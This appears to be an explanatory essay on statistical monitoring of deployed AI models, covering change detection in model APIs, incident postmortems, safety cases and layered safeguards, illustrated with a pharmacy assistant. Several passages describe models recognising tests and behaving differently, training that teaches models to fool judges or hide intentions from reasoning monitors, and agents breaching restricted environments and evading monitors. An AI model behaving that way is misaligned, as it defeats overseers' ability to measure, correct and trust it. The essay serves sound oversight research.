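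Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 alarms reflected real changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Even if all 37 alarms were false, that would be only one per 10,000 hours of tracking. The number of missed changes is more uncertain. The alarm threshold is very high, and the test compares each day's samples only with the previous day's, so, like other tests with adaptive baselines, it would miss a slow change.

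A second method works with endpoints that don't reveal probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) set each model to always pick its most likely token and searched for prompts on which two tokens were practically tied. The reply to such a prompt varies between the two, and even a small change to the model can break the tie. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, taking 3 samples per prompt each day and comparing them with 50 reference samples. Eight endpoints showed lasting changes.

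The provider Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. According to the changelog, on January 29 Together AI began sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model with a similar name. A customer who read the changelog would have known about this switch without running any test. The rule counted a change as lasting only after four days of altered replies, so an operator using it would learn of a change at least four days late.

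Both methods send the same prompts every time, so the model behind a fixed name can have a stable reference distribution even if its use drifts. But the tests are sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, and they don't show whether the change affects any answer the pharmacy cares about. One of the 37 alarms probably came from a superficial change in how the provider's software displayed tokens.

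### When users notice first

Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which Claude got worse for some users. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Chauvin et al., 2025), describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded responses between August and early September 2025. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback.

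In *Anthropic*, a blog post on the episode, Willison quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially ones users had not reported.

Even a monitor with labels could have been slow to detect the bugs. Suppose the tolerated error rate is 5% and the bugs doubled it to 10% for 16% of requests. The overall rate rises to only 5.8%. With a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the delay approximation gives a detection delay of about 7,200 labelled cases, or ten weeks at 100 labels a day. Labelling cases from each model and type of server separately would allow much faster detection, if the operator knew which ones to check.

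The second period was in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes to products built around the model, including Claude Code. All three were resolved by April 20. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the cause was hard to find because each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

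The model's weights and the programming interface had not changed, so hourly probes of that interface would correctly have found no change throughout the six weeks. To catch such a problem, a monitor has to run on the complete product, including its default settings and the software that manages the agent's work.

Both accounts suggest delays of weeks, but they don't show how long detection typically takes, because they exist only for faults that enough people noticed and complained about. A fault that made medical advice slightly less accurate might have produced no complaints, and so no account. Testing whether a betting monitor would have been faster would require the traffic and labels from the period, which the accounts don't include.

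### Test prompts and live traffic

A developer who can't label live traffic may calibrate on test prompts instead. One risk is that the tests may not contain the cases in which the system fails, as Anthropic's evaluations in 2025 illustrate. Another is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

Suppose a model recognises half of a developer's test prompts as tests, and gives a harmful reply to 1% of those and to 5% of all other prompts. The developer then measures a rate of 3%, and with 10,000 test prompts can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.3%. If the model never mistakes a real user for a test, the rate in use is 5%. Using more test prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

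A change alarm whose reference data came from the first weeks of deployment wouldn't detect a model that behaves differently in testing but consistently throughout deployment. Tools that track model versions have a similar weakness, because a provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and serve a consistent model only to those. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect that being discovered would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

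The direct remedy is to calibrate on a random sample of live traffic. Developers already do part of this by drawing large samples and using models to judge the results. Anthropic, for example, has Claude rate whether each conversation succeeded. By that measure, people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. A sample of established users would therefore overstate the success rate of the whole service, and a wave of new users could lower that rate without any change in the model.

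The ChatGPT study lacks a random sample that people have checked, because nobody read any of its messages. Chatterji and colleagues instead compared their classifiers with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share. WildChat's users chatted with a different service, so this check can't supply the fair sample that Zhang and colleagues' correction for a biased judge needs.

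The ChatGPT sample also left out logged-out users, people who had opted out of training on their data, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions protect privacy and make sense in a study of ordinary use. In a safety calibration, they could remove the cases that matter most, since banned accounts presumably include many of the people who tried to misuse the system.

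### Medical devices and the missing numbers

Medicine should be an easier setting for monitoring, because a diagnostic tool has one stated purpose and later tests or a doctor's diagnosis often supply a label. Even so, a review of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 9% had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some hospitals may monitor tools that came without a plan, and having a plan doesn't guarantee good monitoring.

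Advocates of statistically valid monitoring object that current monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and that it starts only after something has gone wrong. They want hospitals to run two separate hypothesis tests, one for a change in the data and one for a decline in performance, each with a stated error rate. The update to the clinical scribe in San Francisco, for instance, should have triggered only the first test. A regulator could also check the stated error rates before approving a device.

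No developer or public body appears to have published a false-alarm rate or a detection delay for a change monitor in live use on a general-purpose system. The version trackers come closest, with at most one false alarm per 10,000 hours on average, but they monitor only the model's responses to fixed prompts, and their rate of missed changes has not been measured. An operator of a general-purpose assistant therefore can't repeat the pharmacy's calculation for an October without alarms, which requires the probability that the monitor would have caught a shift.

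## Published arguments about how far a statistical claim can reach

Without published detection rates for live monitors, researchers disagree about what an operator can claim. Some statisticians want to monitor the whole system as a single process. Engineers from safety-critical industries doubt that a general-purpose system has clear enough limits for that.

### Suspending a guarantee and rebuilding it

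In *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, the statistician Yao Xie proposes that operators monitor a deployed language model much as factories monitor production. The operator scores each completed interaction, which consists of the prompt, the response and any feedback that follows. The score might record, for instance, whether the customer had to correct the assistant. The operator then runs a change detector on the scores. After an alarm, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and rebuild it under the new conditions.

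Xie's most useful idea for agents is to test whether the distribution of the next score, given everything before it, has changed. In the earlier refusal example, the questions that customers reworded after an apology would then count as normal. But the operator would need to know how each score normally depends on the conversation so far, and nobody has a reliable model of that for free text.

Xie's article is an invited discussion and proves no new results. It cites existing theorems on false alarms and delays in change detection, long-run coverage for any sequence of cases, and confidence bounds that hold however often someone checks them. The rest of the article outlines a research programme. Xie leaves the operator to choose the score and estimate how it normally behaves, and cites no theorem for the full cycle of alarm, suspension and rebuilding.

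That cycle could leave the assistant without a guarantee for long periods. The pharmacy's original threshold took 999 labelled questions, so at 100 labels a day, rebuilding it takes ten days. With one alarm a month, the assistant would have no guarantee for about a third of the time. The staff can't save time by reusing the cases that set off the alarm, because those cases were selected for being unusual. If use keeps drifting during the ten days, the new sample will mix questions from several stages of the drift.

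### Separate contracts for separate layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe. They propose three layers, each with a contract that states what the layer assumes, what it guarantees, and with what probability. Applied to the pharmacy's refill agent, the layers might look like this:

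- The user layer checks the plan before the agent acts. Is this customer allowed to order, and does the plan follow the pharmacy's rules?
- The operational layer checks the situation. Is the prescription still valid, and is this an order the agent may place without a pharmacist?
- The functional layer enforces limits during the work, such as a maximum quantity per order.

Each layer's guarantee assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds, so a run is safe only if all three hold. If each layer fails in at most 1% of runs, then by the union bound at most 3% of runs have any failure, however the failures are related. The worst case of 3% occurs when the failures never overlap.

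If the operator knows more, she can multiply success rates:

P(safe) = P(user layer holds) × P(operational layer holds, given the first does) × P(functional layer holds, given both do)

Multiplying three factors of 99% gives 97.03%. This rule does not require the layers to be independent, because each later factor counts only the runs in which the earlier layers held. Multiplying rates measured over all runs would require independence.

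Multiplying three 1% failure rates gives one in a million, the probability that all three layers fail in the same run if their failures are independent. That would be the system's failure rate only if each layer could stop every kind of harm alone. Here each layer covers a different danger, and a quantity limit won't detect an expired prescription. Even if each layer could stop every harm, the probability that all three fail together could be as high as 1% if their failures aren't independent. Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on the same language model may fail together, for example because of one hostile prompt.

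One of their formulas is supposed to give a lower bound on safety but gives an upper bound. It starts from the union bound and adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, so a run in which all three layers fail is added back three times instead of twice. In their worked example it gives 83.0%, more than the exact value of 82.6%. If three layers failed in exactly the same 1% of runs, it would give 100% when the true figure is 99%. The union bound and the rule for conditional rates are correct.

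The contracts also take more data than a direct test of the whole agent. An operator needs 408 runs without a failure for each layer to show with 95% confidence that three separately tested layers each fail in less than 1% of runs. She needs 99 such runs to show with the same confidence that the whole agent fails in less than 3% of runs. Testing the layers separately does let her see where a fault lies, but Bensalem and colleagues point out that she has to estimate every rate again if she replaces the underlying model.

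These counts assume independent runs, but an agent's steps and layers depend on each other. Bensalem and colleagues therefore describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates anyone can use today. They also want contracts to weaken gradually when conditions drift, which requires a measure of how much two plans differ in meaning. They concede that nobody has such a measure for language models.

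Bensalem and colleagues claim that three layers are necessary because the plan exists before the run, the agent learns the state of the world when the run starts, and its path takes shape only as it acts. A single component could check all three in turn, but they count that as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, which makes their claim true almost by definition. The claim still supports testing the checks separately, so that an auditor can see which one failed.

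### Systems without a defined domain

Traditional safety engineering starts from an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as freeway driving for a truck. Engineers divide the domain into scenarios, list the hazards in each, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, argues that general-purpose AI has no such domain outside narrow uses, and that new releases keep changing what it can do and what harm it can cause.

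Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, discuss systems that must fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing can't establish such a rate, because by the earlier calculation it would take about 3 billion test cases without a failure. Engineers therefore also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI at present.

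They therefore want to trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler components that engineers can verify by conventional means. The pharmacy could add a few lines of code that block any order above the maximum dose. If the code and its dose table are correct, no such order goes through, whatever customers ask. Shift doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the guarantee covers every input rather than an average over a distribution.

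A guard of this kind stops only harms covered by a written rule, so an order for the wrong drug at a permitted dose gets through. A guard that must judge whether free-text advice is dangerous would probably have to use AI itself, and its error rate would again depend on the traffic. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar problem for guards that must perceive their surroundings, and suggest combining different kinds of components and working within very small domains.

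Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses are hard to see in the data. A car may record a safe distance from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumped aside, and a pharmacy transcript may not show that a customer recognised a wrong dose and ignored it.

Counting near misses could greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In the earlier example, detecting a tenfold rise in a one-in-a-million harm took about 328,000 labels. If near misses are 100 times as common as the harm and rise in proportion to it, about 3,300 labels are enough. Counting near misses doesn't help with a new failure that causes harm without any near misses first.

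He also wants designers to be ready to resume design work whenever a new hazard appears. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and added tests and monitoring before restoring it. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard recovery from failure as a major strategy for general-purpose AI, but not where a failure would be irreversible or catastrophic.

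The objection is strong against promises about all future uses but weaker against measurements of past use, because a random sample of last month's traffic represents that month without any list of scenarios. An operator can also restrict an assistant to a defined domain by having it refuse all other requests, but the assistant then has to recognise which requests fall outside the domain. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which leading language models failed to detect 12% of plainly out-of-domain requests and 71% of out-of-domain requests altered to mislead them.

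### Judges that learn from the test

*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* examines training methods meant to keep the probability of bad behaviour below a limit. It mainly warns that learned judges, models used in place of human labellers, can introduce dependence that invalidates the certificate, so a system can appear certified while exceeding the limit.

Suppose the pharmacy's staff label 500 replies and find 40 wrong, or 8%. They tune a judge until it agrees with all 500 labels, then run it on unlabelled traffic. It marks 4% as wrong because it misses half of the bad replies it hasn't seen. The earlier correction for a biased judge compares the judge with the staff on the labelled sample, where they agree, so the estimate stays at 4%. That is below a tolerance of 5%, but the true rate is 8%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the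 sample as elsewhere, which is no longer true after tuning on the sample.

Training the assistant against the judge causes a similar problem. Suppose the judge catches 90 of every 100 bad replies, and training removes exactly those 90. The judge now flags no bad replies, but the other 10 remain. If training also teaches the assistant to write bad replies that the judge accepts, there may be more than 10. The judge's error rate measured before training no longer applies.

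The paper derives conditions under which a certificate becomes valid again. *ProxyGuard* (2026) gives a strict condition for a related problem, in which researchers use a substitute for the real dataset. They must register the audit design beforehand and draw a fresh sample from the real population, and they can't use that sample to build the substitute, fit the model or set the threshold.

The pharmacy could tune its judge on 250 of the labelled replies and audit it on the other 250. If the audit finds 20 wrong replies and the judge marks 10 of them, the correction adds 4 points and the estimate is 8%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The staff can't reuse the 250 audit replies after changing the judge or the assistant in response to the result, so every revision requires new labels.

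An independent audit also can't correct bias in its human labels. The framework in *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses imperfect judges to certify language models, but only relative to human labels, so any bias in those labels carries over to the certificate. *Noisy but Valid* advises against relying on such certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the requirements on which developers train and test a model as a sample from a distribution, and its guarantees hold only for that distribution. An AI agent that adapts its tests to the model's behaviour might find more informative ones, but the analysis doesn't cover such tests, so a search for the worst failures doesn't give a failure rate.

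### What a developer's safety case asks of monitoring

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for training its models. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and exclude deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This narrow scope makes a safety case easier to write, because the developer chooses the training tasks, tools and network access, so the context is far better defined than that of a public assistant.

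The guidelines call for live monitoring that catches a large share of harmful actions (high recall), alerts a person on call, and automatically pauses the run before it does harm. In the calibrate-then-monitor argument, these requirements correspond to a prompt alarm and tolerable harm before the alarm.

The pharmacy also lacked a recall figure when it tried to interpret a silent October, and The Indian Express reports no target for recall. To show recall of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a developer would have to stage 29 incidents and catch them all. Showing 99% would require catching all of 299. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of incident its testers invented.

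One other guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from a monitor that reads that reasoning. Another is that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds beyond which they stop further work.

OpenAI had already given some delay targets in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in that hour. The targets also don't cover the time before something flags the behaviour.

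The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports alert delays of about 30 minutes in a simulation of one incident and 15 minutes in a real incident. Catching two incidents out of two is compatible with a recall as low as 22% at 95% confidence. The simulation is also weak evidence, because OpenAI had upgraded the monitor after the original incident.

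By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as already in use and monitoring as covering most internal and external deployments. It also says monitoring depends on how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that this detection becomes harder as models become more capable. A monitor's recall on one model is therefore weak evidence of its recall on that model's successor.

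OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards so that others can help if one fails. The chance that they all fail is the product of their individual failure rates only if the failures are independent. A model capable enough to escape its sandbox may also be better at avoiding the monitor. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the September guidelines would be enough, but thinks that fully implementing them would greatly improve on current practice.

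### Rewriting "safe with 99.9% probability"

Suppose the pharmacy advertises that its assistant "is safe with 99.9% probability". If this means that 99.9% of conversations are harmless, then 10,000 conversations a day include ten harmful ones, and the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000. A claim that the pharmacy could defend might read:

> From October 1 to 31, customers held 310,000 conversations with version 4.2 of the assistant, including its instructions and tools. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of them contained advice that a pharmacist would judge harmful on reading the transcript. From November 1, pharmacists read 100 randomly chosen conversations a day. If the harmful share rises from 0.1% to 1%, the average delay before an alarm is at most about nine days. While the share stays at or below 0.1%, false alarms occur at most about once a year on average.

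The first figure requires pharmacists to read 100 random conversations a day in October and find no harmful ones among the 3,100. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful, the probability of finding none in that sample would be 4.5%.

The second comes from Page's method with bettors. One false alarm a year means one in 36,500 labelled conversations, so the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 36,500. The delay approximation gives an average of about 750 labels. The last harmful case can overshoot the threshold, which raises the average to at most about 910. In nine days at the higher rate, the assistant would have about 800 more harmful conversations than the pharmacy tolerates.

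The rewritten claim no longer includes the single number or the promise about each customer. As with the averages in the earlier examples, the rate can be much higher than 0.1% among customers who ask about drug interactions. The loss counts mild and fatal errors the same, and it misses harm that doesn't appear in the transcript.

It is also less sensitive to small changes. If the harmful share doubles to 0.2%, even a monitor designed to detect that change would need about 27,000 labels, or nine months' worth. The pharmacy's monitor is designed to detect a rise to 1%, so it would probably miss the doubling.

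Calling a model "safe" suggests something about the model itself. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hypothesis about a model's alignment as verifiable only if no other hypothesis predicts the same observed behaviour. A model with good intentions and one that behaves well only while it has reason to could produce identical transcripts during testing. A statistical claim based on those transcripts covers the model's behaviour in them, not its motives.

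October's 0.1% bound doesn't carry over to November either. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) shows how much it would have to rise. The total variation distance between two distributions is roughly the share of cases that would have to change to turn one into the other. If that distance is at most τ, the harmful share can differ by at most τ. So if 1% of November's traffic is new, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. The pharmacy would also need independent evidence for τ, which the certificate doesn't supply. The topics of ChatGPT conversations shifted by about 19 points in a year, which would raise the bound to 19.1%, and the full prompts may have changed by more than their topics.
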